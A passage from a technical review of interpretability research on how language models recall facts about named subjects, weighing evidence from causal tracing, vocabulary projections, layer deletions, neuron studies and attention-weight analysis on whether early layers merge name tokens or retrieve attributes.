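| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

Restoring early attention outputs helps Qwen a lot, but severing them does very little harm. Choe and colleagues attribute this to the many alternative routes through attention. After a further experiment that blocked early attention altogether, they conclude that Qwen stores many of its facts in early attention. The table also fits a simpler account. A clean attention output from early layers contains clean information about the name's other tokens, so restoring the output also restores that information. Severing attention after restoring a state removes little, because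 the other tokens are noisy anyway. The MLP layers still have to process what attention has gathered, in Qwen as in GPT-2.

Vocabulary size does not explain which models depend on early attention. LLaMA-3.2-1B has more than twice as many tokens in its vocabulary as GPT-2 XL, yet both show the effect mainly in early MLP layers. Qwen, which does depend on early attention, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, not much larger than LLaMA's. A larger vocabulary should split fewer names, so if the early MLP effect came only from merging tokens, it might be weaker in LLaMA than in GPT-2 XL. But the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test that.

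### Names of one token

If early MLP layers mainly merge tokens, their effect should be smaller for a name such as "France", which most tokenizers keep as one token. Comparing the effects of restoring hidden states does not test this. Restoring the embedding of a one-token name undoes all the damage, so the indirect effect already equals the total effect at the embedding, before any layer has run. Restoring the embedding of "le" in "The Space Needle" leaves the other tokens noisy. The curves for the two names would therefore differ even if the MLP layers treated both names the same way.

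Restoring MLP outputs avoids this problem but introduces another. The clean output at "France" depends on the token "France", so later layers can use it to identify the name even if the MLP layer has neither merged tokens nor added a fact. The first MLP layer in Pythia, which acts as a second embedding, is an example. We should therefore expect some early MLP effect for one-token names under every interpretation. We learn more by comparing this effect with the effect for longer names. Each should be measured as a fraction of the total effect, because noise on one token may do less damage than noise on four.

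The position of the name can also distort the comparison. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, investigated why a single ROME edit sometimes ruins a model's ability to predict ordinary text. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits involved a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token of a prompt can attend only to itself, and its MLP activations are very different from those at later positions. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the name, its activations became normal. The first tokens of other prompts showed the same abnormality, so it comes from the position and not from the length of the name. But when a prompt opens with the name, only a one-token name has its last token in that position. (Llama models avoid the problem because their tokenizers put a special token before the text.)

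Choe and colleagues appear to have published the only traces restricted to one-token names. To test whether Qwen's early attention effect came from multi-token names, they rewrote prompts to get 100 facts about one-token subjects and traced four models. The early MLP effect remained in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, and the early attention effect remained in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model built on it.

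Merging tokens therefore can't be the whole explanation of the early MLP effect, but it could still be most of it. Choe and colleagues published heatmaps without effect sizes, and the subjects and prompts differ from those in their main experiment, so it is unclear how much the effect shrank, if it did.

Chunking cannot explain the strong attention effect at one-token names in Qwen, because attention has no other pieces of the name to gather. However, attention can copy information from a position to itself, so a clean attention output could restore the identity of a token obscured by noise without merging tokens or recalling facts. The attention peak in GPT-J could have this cause instead of chunking, and tracing GPT-J on one-token names would help test this.

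In all four models, the token right after a one-token name had a stronger effect than the token right after a longer name. Choe and colleagues suggest that a model normally accumulates knowledge over the tokens of a name, and continues on the next token when the name is too short. If so, some of the processing at the end of a long name is also needed for a one-token name, and is hard to explain as merging because a one-token name has no other tokens to merge. But the stronger effect could also come from combining the name with the first words of the question.

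Some individual traces that Meng and colleagues published come close to a one-token test within a longer name. When GPT-2 XL recalls who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive MLP effect is at "Windows". When it recalls where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive effect is at "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" contributes little. The title "Madame" seems to be enough for recalling where Madame de Montesson died, presumably because it suggests France. But the model needs the final letter of "NTFS", a Microsoft file system, to recall its developer.

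In these examples, the strong effect appears as soon as the model has enough of the name to answer. "Windows" identifies Microsoft without "Media Player", so the model does not have to merge the full name first. This counts against the idea that the early site always reflects where a name is completed, but the model could still be building a key for "Windows" alone. The examples are also hand-picked, and "Madame" looks more like a guess than a recalled fact.

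Adding noise to one token of a name at a time would show how much each token contributes to the state at the last one. Meng and colleagues add noise to the whole name at once, and so do the replications by Hase, Fierro and Choe and their colleagues. No one seems to have published a clean comparison by name length either. That would require one-token and longer names that the model knows equally well, the same questions about both, some text before each name, and separate results for the first MLP layer.

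## Deleting MLP updates and counting the words a subject calls up

The claim that early MLP layers enrich a name with facts comes mainly from Geva and colleagues, who studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They turned the state at the last subject token into a list of words and counted how many related to the subject. Then they deleted the outputs of some layers and counted again.

### Turning a state into a list of words

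To predict the next token, a model multiplies its final state by a matrix to score every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can use the same matrix to project a state from an earlier layer onto the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped there. Many call this method the logit lens.

At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" include "Marvel", "Avenger", "comics", "armor" and "Stark". At layer 22 of GPT-J, those for the American football player Joe Montana include "NFL" and "quarterback". GPT-2 XL's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, has "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also, mistakenly, "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The lists show only which words are associated with a subject, not whether "Marvel", for example, is Iron Man's publisher, employer or enemy.

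Geva and colleagues measure how well such a list fits its subject with what they call the attributes rate:

1. They search Wikipedia for 100 paragraphs about the subject and keep those with the exact name in the text or in a title, a little under 60 on average.
2. They split these paragraphs into tokens and remove duplicates, common words and very short tokens. This leaves about 1,100 candidates per subject.
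3. They take the 50 top tokens from the projected state. The attributes rate is the percentage of these that are among the candidates.

Fifty random tokens from the vocabulary would score about 2%. At the last subject token, the rate rises through the layers to nearly 50% in both models. It stays much lower at the first subject token, the token after the subject and the end of the prompt.

Some of that 50% isn't specific to the subject. Montana's list includes "career", "National" and "Award", which would fit thousands of other athletes. The paragraphs also usually contain the subject's name, and Geva and colleagues don't mention removing its tokens from the candidates, so a state that only identified the name could still score above zero.

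They also checked whether the related words were already there in the embeddings, before any layer had run.

| What they projected | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| The name's best single token | 19.3% | 28.6% |
| The average of all its tokens | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| The state at the last subject token, upper layers | nearly 50% | nearly 50% |

The embeddings of the separate pieces therefore account for only part of the list, and the layers must add the rest. But averaging embeddings is a crude way to merge a name, so the low scores in the second row don't show how a properly merged name would score.

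### Deleting ten layers at a time

To find out which layers add the words, Geva and colleagues zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive MLP layers at the last subject token and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Zeroing early MLP outputs reduced the rate by about 88% on average, which would take a rate of 50% down to 6%. Zeroing attention outputs instead reduced it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed a similar pattern.

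They concluded that the attributes come mainly from the early MLP layers, and others have accepted this conclusion. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a review, cites such interventions as evidence confirming that enrichment happens mainly in MLP layers.

However, suppose the early layers only build a key for "Iron Man", and layers 20 to 30 use this key to write "Marvel" and "comics". Without the key, the later layers could not look up these words, so the words would still be missing at layer 40.

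| Layers deleted | If early layers write the words | If early layers build a key and middle layers look it up |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Words disappear | Words disappear |
| Middle | Words remain | Words disappear |

Only deleting the middle layers distinguishes the two accounts. Geva and colleagues describe deleting the early layers as destructive, which counts against a lookup that happens entirely within one later block of ten layers. But if the lookup extends over twenty layers, deleting ten of them could leave many of the words in place.

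The small effect of deleting attention is a problem for the merging account. If the early MLP layers mainly merged tokens, they would first need attention to bring information from "Iron" to "Man". Deleting attention in the same layers should then do about as much damage as deleting the MLP outputs, but it does at most about a third as much. Later attention layers could still bring in the missing information, but later MLP layers could equally make up for deleted early ones. Perhaps the last token alone is often enough to suggest related words.

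If lost merging explains only part of the 88%, the rest may not all come from lost facts. Deleting the bottom ten MLP layers also removes the first one, which in some models acts as a second embedding of each token. Another experiment by Geva and colleagues suggests that the first layer matters a great deal. When they fed early states of the name to later attention layers, those layers became up to 50% less likely to produce the answer. Using later states improved this, and most of the improvement came with the first layer. Deleting only the first MLP layer would show how much of the 88% comes from it.

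### When the words appear

The related words appear well after the layers they depend on. At layer 25 of GPT-2 XL, more than halfway through the model, the top tokens for the ice hockey player Mark Messier include "Jr", "Sr", "era" and "Clarence". By layer 35 they include "hockey", "NHL", "Rangers" and "Oilers". For "iPod Classic", layer 25 gives "Edition", "Series" and "Mini", and "Apple" appears by layer 35. (GPT-J already has "Apple" at layer 13 of 28.) One would expect this kind of delay if early layers built a key and later layers looked it up.

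But the delay may also come from the projection, which works poorly on early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the projection produces nothing interpretable before layer 21. The same feature can have different directions in different layers, but the projection assumes the last layer's directions throughout. Belrose and colleagues therefore train a separate correction for each layer. They note that the plain projection works reasonably well for GPT-2, so the problem may be smaller there.

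The attributes rate can also miss attributes in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that very frequent tokens dominate the predictions decoded from these layers. Geva and colleagues remove common words from their candidates, so a list full of such tokens scores close to zero even if attributes rank lower in the list. They acknowledge that the projection is only approximate in early layers, but point out that the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the projection is more accurate. This rise is good evidence that the state becomes richer in related words at some point, but it doesn't show that the early layers write them.

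Single neurons give better evidence for early writing. Geva and colleagues projected the output vectors of the neurons that contribute most to the state in layers 1 to 20 of GPT-2 XL, and found words that a pure lookup key would not contain. In layer 4, one neuron promotes "violin", "opera" and "composer" for the composer Leonard Bernstein, and a different one promotes "hockey" and "NHL" for Brett Hull, another hockey player.

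These examples are hand-picked, and Geva and colleagues did not measure how common they are. The neurons also seem to represent broad fields more than facts about one person. The neuron for Mark Walters, an English footballer, promotes "midfielder" but also "touchdowns" and "rebounds". For United Launch Alliance, a spacecraft launch company, a layer 1 neuron promotes "rockets" and "aircraft", but the token "Launch" alone might be enough to cause this.

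### What attention takes from the name

Even if the state at the name contains attributes, the model may not use them. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. For 68% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's output at the end of the prompt had the answer as its top token.

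This fits the idea that attention picks the requested attribute out of an enriched state. But when attention produced the answer, the answer's average rank in the projected state at the name was about 1,000, far outside the top 50 tokens used to compute the attributes rate. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head linked one of the name's tokens to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". Such a head could supply the fact even if it received only a key.

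Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) provide stronger evidence in *Summing Up The Facts* that the name's state already contains the attributes. In Pythia 2.8B, they found heads that extract a particular kind of attribute from a name regardless of the question. One of them promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country. A head's linear transformation has a low rank, so it can use only a small part of the state. It would be hard for such a head to store a separate answer for each of many unrelated keys, but it can easily promote "basketball" for many players if their states already share a "basketball" direction.

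*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) describes a different route for questions with several right answers. Attention mainly copies the subject itself to the end of the prompt, where MLP layers promote the answers. This late lookup requires only a state that identifies the subject.

Both routes concern facts that a model learned in training. When the prompt itself states the fact, such as the name of someone's dog, the model seems to read it from that part of the prompt. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) reports that, in two small Qwen models, swapping the state at the question's subject token did not change the answer.

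### Measuring enrichment in newer models

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, measured directly what each MLP layer writes at the last subject token. They projected the layer's output and compared its score for the subject's own attributes with its score for another subject's, which controls for words that fit any subject. They also excluded the tokens of the name. They took one list of attributes from a dataset of facts and another from Wikipedia. In all five models, MLP outputs scored higher for the subject's own attributes, but mostly in late layers.

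| Model | Number of layers | Peak layer, dataset of facts | Peak layer, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 30 | 30 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 23 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 24 | 26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 21 | 30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 45 | 0 |

Layers are numbered from 0, and the peaks exclude the final layer, where the effect in Llama and Qwen was even larger. Much of this late writing cannot contribute to the answer. After layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, only one attention layer remains to carry information from the name to the end of the prompt, and after the final layer there is none. The words that are easiest to see at a name are therefore not necessarily the ones the model uses. Here too, the projection may make early writing look weaker than it is.

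Kukreja and colleagues then set the early MLP outputs at the subject to zero. The score of the right answer fell by 3.1 to 5.5, depending on the model. A fall of 3.1 makes the answer about 22 times less likely relative to a token whose score is unchanged. The score also fell when they replaced the early outputs instead of removing them, so the drop isn't only due to zero being an unnatural value. They conclude that the complete outputs matter, but unlike Geva and colleagues, they don't attribute the whole effect to the attributes measured in those outputs.

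A trained probe avoids some of the problems of projection, because it can learn how each layer represents an attribute. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on five models, including Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on held-out names. Each score was one divided by the rank the probe gave the correct answer, so a perfect probe would get 1. For facts about people, the average was 0.44 at the embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer, usually 50–80% of the way through the model. The embedding at the last subject token contains only the last piece of the name, so much of the final score may come from guessing based on surnames. The rise above 0.44 supports enrichment, as Ravfogel and colleagues say, but it continues well beyond the first few layers.

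Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small one-layer models on random facts, with a single token for each subject. When the embeddings were trainable, the models stored the attributes there, and the MLP only selected the one requested. When they froze the embeddings at random values, which made them pure keys, the MLP had to learn the lookup. Both versions could memorize all the facts, but with 16 facts per subject, the random keys needed at least 512 dimensions, while the trained embeddings needed 128. Training can therefore produce either enriched embeddings or a lookup in the MLP. A name of several tokens has no embedding of its own, so in a real model some layer would have to create the enriched state.

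### Models that depend on early attention

Choe and colleagues repeated the deletion experiment on newer models, with blocks of five layers and a more generous count that includes any token close enough in meaning to a candidate. In GPT-2 XL and most LLaMA models, deleting early MLP outputs caused a large drop in the count. In most Qwen models, deleting early attention outputs also caused a large drop.

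This drop may not mean that Qwen stores facts in attention, for the same reason as before. Without early attention, the tokens of a name stay separate, so later layers may fail to look the name up even if attention stores no facts. Repeating the deletion on one-token names would help test this, but Choe and colleagues report only causal traces for those names.

Their results also vary within model families. LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the deletion experiment, although its causal trace showed no clear attention effect at the last subject token. A 7B DeepSeek model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results. MLP width, the number of attention heads and the type of attention did not explain which models rely on early attention.

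The evidence is thinner for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) traced two such models but restored outputs only at the end of the prompt, so their experiment doesn't test for enrichment at the name.

### Recognizing a subject without its name

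Models that accept images offer another way to test what early layers contribute, because a picture of a subject has no name tokens to merge. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) first found that early MLP and attention layers at the name matter in all the text models they examined. They then studied three LLaVA models, which connect an image encoder to an existing text model. These models often identified the subject of a picture correctly but failed to recall facts that the original text model knew. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of questions correctly, compared with 30% for its text model.

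Linear probes could identify what was in a picture only from the middle layers onward, after the early MLP layers had run. When Venhoff and colleagues copied early MLP outputs for the written name from the text model into the LLaVA models, they recovered 35% of the lost accuracy. Copying them to random positions recovered 16%.

If early layers only produced a key that identifies the subject, a model that identified the subject from a picture should still be able to look up the facts in later layers. The LLaVA models' failure therefore suggests that early layers do some of the retrieval. But the later layers may need a key in the form that a written name produces, or the models may recognize the subject of a picture only after the lookup layers have run.

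Venhoff and colleagues also copied the LLaVA models' own later states back to earlier layers, so that those layers could process the subject again. This recovered only 13%, no better than the random positions. If early layers could retrieve facts from any good representation of the subject, it should have recovered more. But in two of the three models the copied states came from layers 6 to 16, which may have been too early for them to represent the subject clearly.

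## Neurons that respond to multi-token words and names

The idea that early layers merge tokens came from examining neurons one at a time. Deleting or copying whole blocks of layers doesn't show what each neuron responds to.

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues tried to build models that people could interpret. Many neurons in ordinary models respond to several apparently unrelated things, so they replaced the usual nonlinear function in the MLP layers with one that discourages this. The new function multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax, which is large only if that input is much larger than the others in the layer. For example, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) barely change, while each input in (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter. Training therefore favors representing something with one strongly active neuron instead of many weakly active ones.

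In the early layers of these models, they found a neuron that responds to "ing" when it completes "Trending". Another responds to "Libertarian", which consists of the tokens "Libert" and "arian". But some early neurons do not merge tokens. Three respond to the single token "die", one in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. Others distinguish "<" in Python code from "<" in web pages. So "detokenization" also covered working out what a single token means in context from the start. Such neurons could be one reason Choe and colleagues still found an early MLP effect for one-token names.

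Elhage and colleagues called their picture of the layers very preliminary. They judged neurons mainly by the passages that activated them most strongly. They later became more pessimistic about this method because a neuron may respond to quite different things when it is less active.

### Sparse probes for pairs of words

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for similar neurons in ordinary models, using seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 21 pairs of words that mean something different together than apart, such as "social security", "prime factors" and "credit card", and collected about 168,000 short passages. Some passages ended in one of these pairs, while the rest ended in a phrase that kept only one word of a pair, in its original position, such as "social media" or "national security".

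They then trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that can use only a small number of neurons, k. An ordinary probe on one MLP layer of Pythia 1B could use all 8,192 neurons. A sparse probe with k = 1 has to find the one neuron whose activation best separates "social security" from the other passages. The method has three steps:

1. Record every neuron's activation at the last token of each passage.
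2. Shortlist the neurons whose average activation differs most between passages with the pair and passages without it.
3. Find the k neurons on the shortlist that classify the passages best together, and test them on new passages.

A probe that uses so few neurons can't easily memorize its training examples. The researchers left out the first MLP layer because in Pythia it processes each token separately.

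For every pair, many single neurons almost perfectly separated passages containing it from the other passages. Running the models on much more text showed that these neurons also responded to many unrelated sequences. One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors" but also to "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on "he" in German words starting with "Schönhe", and none of the 20 were on either English phrase.

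A neuron can pass this test without being specific to the combination. Suppose its input increases by 1 for "social" and by 1 for "security". The pair then scores 2 and every other passage scores at most 1, so a probe with a threshold of 1.5 makes no mistakes, even though the score is only a sum. (The argument with four names does not apply to a single pair.) To respond only to the pair, the neuron also needs a negative bias, like the neuron for "Men" and "nea". Gurnee and colleagues found large input weights and strongly negative biases in the early layers, which suggests that many neurons there work this way.

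### How shared neurons can identify a name

A model needs to recognize far more word sequences than it has neurons. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, which has about five million neurons, has probably learned about more people than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of shared neurons.

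For example, suppose three neurons all respond to "social security". The first also responds to "prime factors", the second to "high school" and the third to "blood pressure". "Social security" activates all three, while each of the other pairs activates only one. The sum of their activations therefore identifies "social security", although none of the neurons is specific to it. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons like this in a single layer. Each responded to many other things, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" from nearly everything else they observed.

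Superposition suits word sequences because only one pair can end at a given token. The model never has to represent "social security" and "prime factors" at the same position, so their shared neurons cause little confusion. The lookup key for "Pietro Mennea" could likewise be a combination of many neurons that also respond to other names.

This also makes it harder to test whether the neurons matter, because if dozens of neurons respond to a pair, removing one should change very little. The ablations that Gurnee and colleagues describe are of other types of neuron. Removing a neuron that responds to French text increased prediction error on French by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the largest model. Removing neurons that respond to people's gender, to their occupation or to whether they are alive had very little effect on the models' answers, either because other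 neurons had the same effect or because the removed neurons were only responding to facts that earlier layers had already retrieved. For the word pairs, the evidence is a correlation between the pair and the neurons' activity.

The 21 pairs also include hardly any names, and "North America" is the clearest exception. The same researchers found neurons that respond to the names of particular types of athlete, but these neurons also responded to almost any word connected with the sport. The supposed ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. Google DeepMind's researchers later ran more specific tests on athletes' names.

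### What the neurons write

A neuron that responds to a name could add a key, a fact or both, so researchers have to examine its output vector as well as its activations. This is easiest in a one-layer model, where a neuron can affect the answer only by raising or lowering the scores of next tokens. In one such model, Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that responds to base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of random-looking characters. Its output vector promotes tokens that look like base64, which confirms that it is a base64 neuron.

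Later layers of a deep model may use an early neuron's output in ways that have little to do with the words it promotes directly. The output may also remove information. In the OPT models, for example, many early neurons that detect a token or short sequence write vectors that partly erase that input from the state. Such a neuron could help replace the pieces of a name with something new, but its output vector alone would not show what replaces them.

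Superposition is another problem for the idea that single neurons write facts. A neuron adds the same vector, in different amounts, for everything it responds to, so if the "prime factors" neuron wrote "mathematics", it would also do so for "International Coven". This is harmless if the neurons only form a key, because later layers can identify the name from the whole combination of neurons. The combination could also write a fact, if each of thirty neurons contributed a small part of "mathematics" and the rest of their outputs cancelled. But then no single output vector would look much like the fact, and finding out what the layer had written would require adding up the outputs of all the neurons active on a name and comparing the total with the totals for other names.

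Even then, the difference between a key and an attribute may not be sharp. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the feature "is in Paris" may just be the average of features such as "is the Eiffel Tower" and "is the Louvre". Suppose each landmark has its own unit-length key, perpendicular to the others. A later component that takes the dot product of the state with the sum of the Paris keys gets 1 for every Paris landmark and 0 for every other, so it can retrieve the city from the keys alone. The model can learn this sum because all the landmarks appeared in its training data, but a probe would still fail on landmarks held out from its own training. With many thousands of names, however, small overlaps between the keys would add up and obscure the answer.

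### Do neurons have one main job?

How neurons group names therefore matters, because a neuron that responds to many hockey players could easily write "hockey" for all of them. Neurons that respond to unrelated names are better suited to building keys.

In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that neurons mostly group related things. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes the essay at length. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs. He also studied a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model in which Meng and colleagues first traced facts. From that sample, he estimates that about 70% of the model's neurons have one main meaning, according to *AI models may not be so opaque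 after all* in the Hindustan Times. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of them.

Cammarata thinks many neurons look mixed because they start with one pattern and branch out to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded strings in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr". Perhaps "prime factors" and "International Coven" also have something in common that nobody has noticed.

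IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* that Neel Nanda is not convinced. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked on the sparse probes, says Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look mixed.

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to, at least for GPT-2 XL. Gurnee and colleagues expect much more superposition in the first quarter of a model's layers than in the rest, and the 30% of GPT-2 XL neurons without one main meaning could include every neuron in that quarter. In Qwen3-32B, though, the 10% without one main meaning could make up at most 40% of the first quarter. If Cammarata's estimate is right and his sample covers all layers evenly, most early neurons in that model have one main meaning.

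That job could still be detecting tokens. A neuron for "iy" has a clear meaning but adds no facts about anything. The version that also responds to "do it yourself" is more interesting because it connects two forms of an expression that have no words in common. An abstract representation would do this, unlike a key built only from a name's tokens. It would help to know how many early-layer neurons connect different names for one person in this way.

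### Reading the attention weights

A neuron at "nea" can detect "Men" only if attention has brought information about "Men" to that position. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues used only the weights of the smallest GPT-2 to work out which tokens its first attention layer tends to combine.

GPT-2 starts with an embedding e for each token and adds a second vector p for the token's position in the text. The attention layer then divides the sum by its standard deviation, σ:

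x = (e + p) / σ

Each head gets its attention weights by applying a softmax to a set of scores. At position i, the score for position j is

score(i, j) = xᵢ W xⱼᵀ + b xⱼᵀ

where W is a matrix and b a vector, both computed from the head's weights. The full formula has further terms that depend only on position i. Kamoda and colleagues drop them, because they add the same amount to every score and a softmax ignores such additions. Replacing each x with (e + p) / σ and multiplying out gives six terms, shown here without the division by σ.

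| Term | What it depends on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| eᵢ W eⱼᵀ | Both tokens | In some heads, favours tokens that form a word or name together |
| pᵢ W pⱼᵀ | Both positions | Rises and falls in waves, but favours nearby tokens |
| b pⱼᵀ | Position j | Favours nearby tokens |
| b eⱼᵀ | Token j | In some heads, favours rare tokens |
| pᵢ W eⱼᵀ and eᵢ W pⱼᵀ | One token and one position | Small |

The first term shows which tokens a head associates with each other. At "iens", head 7 gives its highest scores, out of all 50,257 tokens, to "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". At "Einstein" it gives a high score to "Albert", and at "Obama" both "President" and "Michelle" are among its top three. Kamoda and colleagues also measured how well each head's scores separate token pairs common in web text from other pairs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Head 7 scored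 0.88. Head 1 scored 0.40, because it mostly attends to copies of the same token.

The preference for rare tokens should help with names, whose tokens are often rare. In head 7, the correlation between a token's frequency and the fourth term in the table is −0.68.

These results support the idea that attention starts to gather the pieces of a name in the first layer. They don't show how much of the merging happens in attention and how much in the MLP, because the decomposition covers only the attention pattern, not what attention copies or what the MLP layer does afterwards.

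In principle, attention can do some of the combining. If a head gives "Michael" a weight of 0.6 when the current token is "Jordan" but only 0.2 when it is "Duncan", it adds three times as much of "Michael" to the state at "Jordan". The state is then no longer an exact sum of one vector for the first name and another for the surname. But the head adds the same direction in both cases, just in different amounts. Adding something unique to Michael Jordan, rather than more of "Michael", requires a nonlinear step such as an MLP neuron. The effect of attention also seems small in Pythia 2.8B, where Google DeepMind's researchers found that the state after two layers is close to such a sum.

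Other first-layer neurons in the same small GPT-2 similarly rely on attention heads. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) finds that some heads in that layer produce roughly linear summaries of the surrounding text, which MLP neurons use to detect broader properties, such as whether the text is in American or Commonwealth English.

Kamoda and colleagues studied only one layer of one small model, and they point out a gap in their explanation. A token that is already a whole word doesn't need to be merged with its neighbours, so the model should have some way of turning the merging off. They leave the search for this mechanism to future work.

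### Deleting and swapping layers

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* made the name "detokenization" more widely known. In it, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark describe detokenization as the first of four stages that all language models go through. They deleted single layers or swapped two neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and measured how the predictions changed on ordinary text.

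Deleting the first layer or swapping it with the second was catastrophic. The models did not settle on one wrong answer but spread their predictions over a great many tokens. The middle layers mattered much less. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy after these changes, and swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one. Based on this and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose the following stages:

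| Stage | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines nearby tokens into words and entities |
| Feature engineering | Builds features that depend on the context |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns these features into candidates for the next token |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that add noise to the prediction |

The damage from deleting the first layer is weak evidence that the layer merges tokens, since Lad and colleagues themselves describe it as an extension of the embedding.

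As evidence of merging, they rely mostly on earlier work, including the neurons for word pairs, but they also add a test. If early layers merge tokens, attention there should concentrate on nearby tokens. They found that early layers do give more of their attention to the previous five tokens than later layers do. In the first few layers, attention outputs are also large compared with MLP outputs. Both findings fit a stage in which attention gathers the pieces of a name, but the model would also need nearby tokens to work out grammar.

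A more direct test would be to delete each early layer and compare the damage at the last token of multi-token words with the damage at single-token words. Averages over ordinary text could hide a large effect on names, because most tokens in such text are common words.

Lad and colleagues assign the MLP layers that matter for factual recall to the second stage, feature engineering, after the model has merged the name's tokens, so their scheme also doesn't imply that the early site mainly merges tokens. They add that the stages overlap and that particular kinds of token may be processed differently, for example in factual recall.

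## How Pythia 2.8B looks up an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who devised the example of Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, traced how Pythia 2.8B gets from the tokens of an athlete's name to the athlete's sport. They found that attention combines the name's tokens in the first two layers, and five MLP layers then do most of the lookup, but they could not explain how the neurons in those layers do it.

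### From 1,500 athletes to one attention head

Google DeepMind's researchers used two-line prompts. The first line was always "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and the second asked for another athlete's sport in the same form. Without the example, the model tended to continue with "his" or "her". The researchers chose golf because none of the other athletes played it, so the example would not favour any of the possible answers.

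The researchers started with several thousand athletes from Wikidata. They kept 1,500 who played baseball, basketball or American football and for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. The full model is therefore right about all of them. They then simplified the model step by step and checked how often it still preferred the right sport. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

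For each attention head and MLP layer at the end of the prompt, the researchers replaced only its direct contribution to the final scores, using its output for an athlete from a different sport. A small number of heads had a large effect, and these mostly attend to the last token of the name. Since the effect is direct, no later MLP layer has to turn these heads' output into a sport. This makes it unlikely that attention just copies a key to the end of the prompt for later MLP layers to look up the sport, a possibility that causal tracing had left open.

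The most important head is L16H20, which is head 20 in layer 16 (layers are numbered from 0). At the end of the prompt, it attends to the name and raises the score of the right sport. It is also active at the last token of the name, where it mostly attends to that same token. The next five most important heads get much of their effect from what L16H20 writes there. Some of these five are specialized, such as L19H24, which is consistently important only for baseball players.

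With its attention weights fixed, a head is linear, and so, essentially, is the model's output layer. Combining the two gives one direction, r, for each sport:

score of a sport = r · (state at the last name token − average state)

This is a linear probe that required no training, so it can't have memorized the athletes' names. The researchers used it to replace everything the model does with the name from layer 16 onwards, and accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. Part of this drop probably comes from long names. The model may recognize someone from the first four tokens of a five-token name, in which case L16H20 can attend to the fourth token instead of the last.

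The same probe, applied to earlier layers, was right for about 90% of athletes by layer 6, and its accuracy had largely levelled off by layer 8. The sport is therefore available at the name long before L16H20 reads it.

### Removing what the lookup does not need

The example about Tiger Woods might have prompted the model to retrieve sports. To check this, the researchers gave it only the athlete's name, preceded by a start-of-text marker. The probe's accuracy fell only slightly. The model therefore retrieves the sport even without a prompt about sports, as one would expect if early layers enrich every familiar name.

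Next they replaced the outputs of all attention layers from layer 2 onwards with their averages. This also did little harm, whereas removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic. Attention therefore gathers nearly all the necessary information from other tokens in the first two layers. After that, MLP layers working on a single position are enough to look up the sport.

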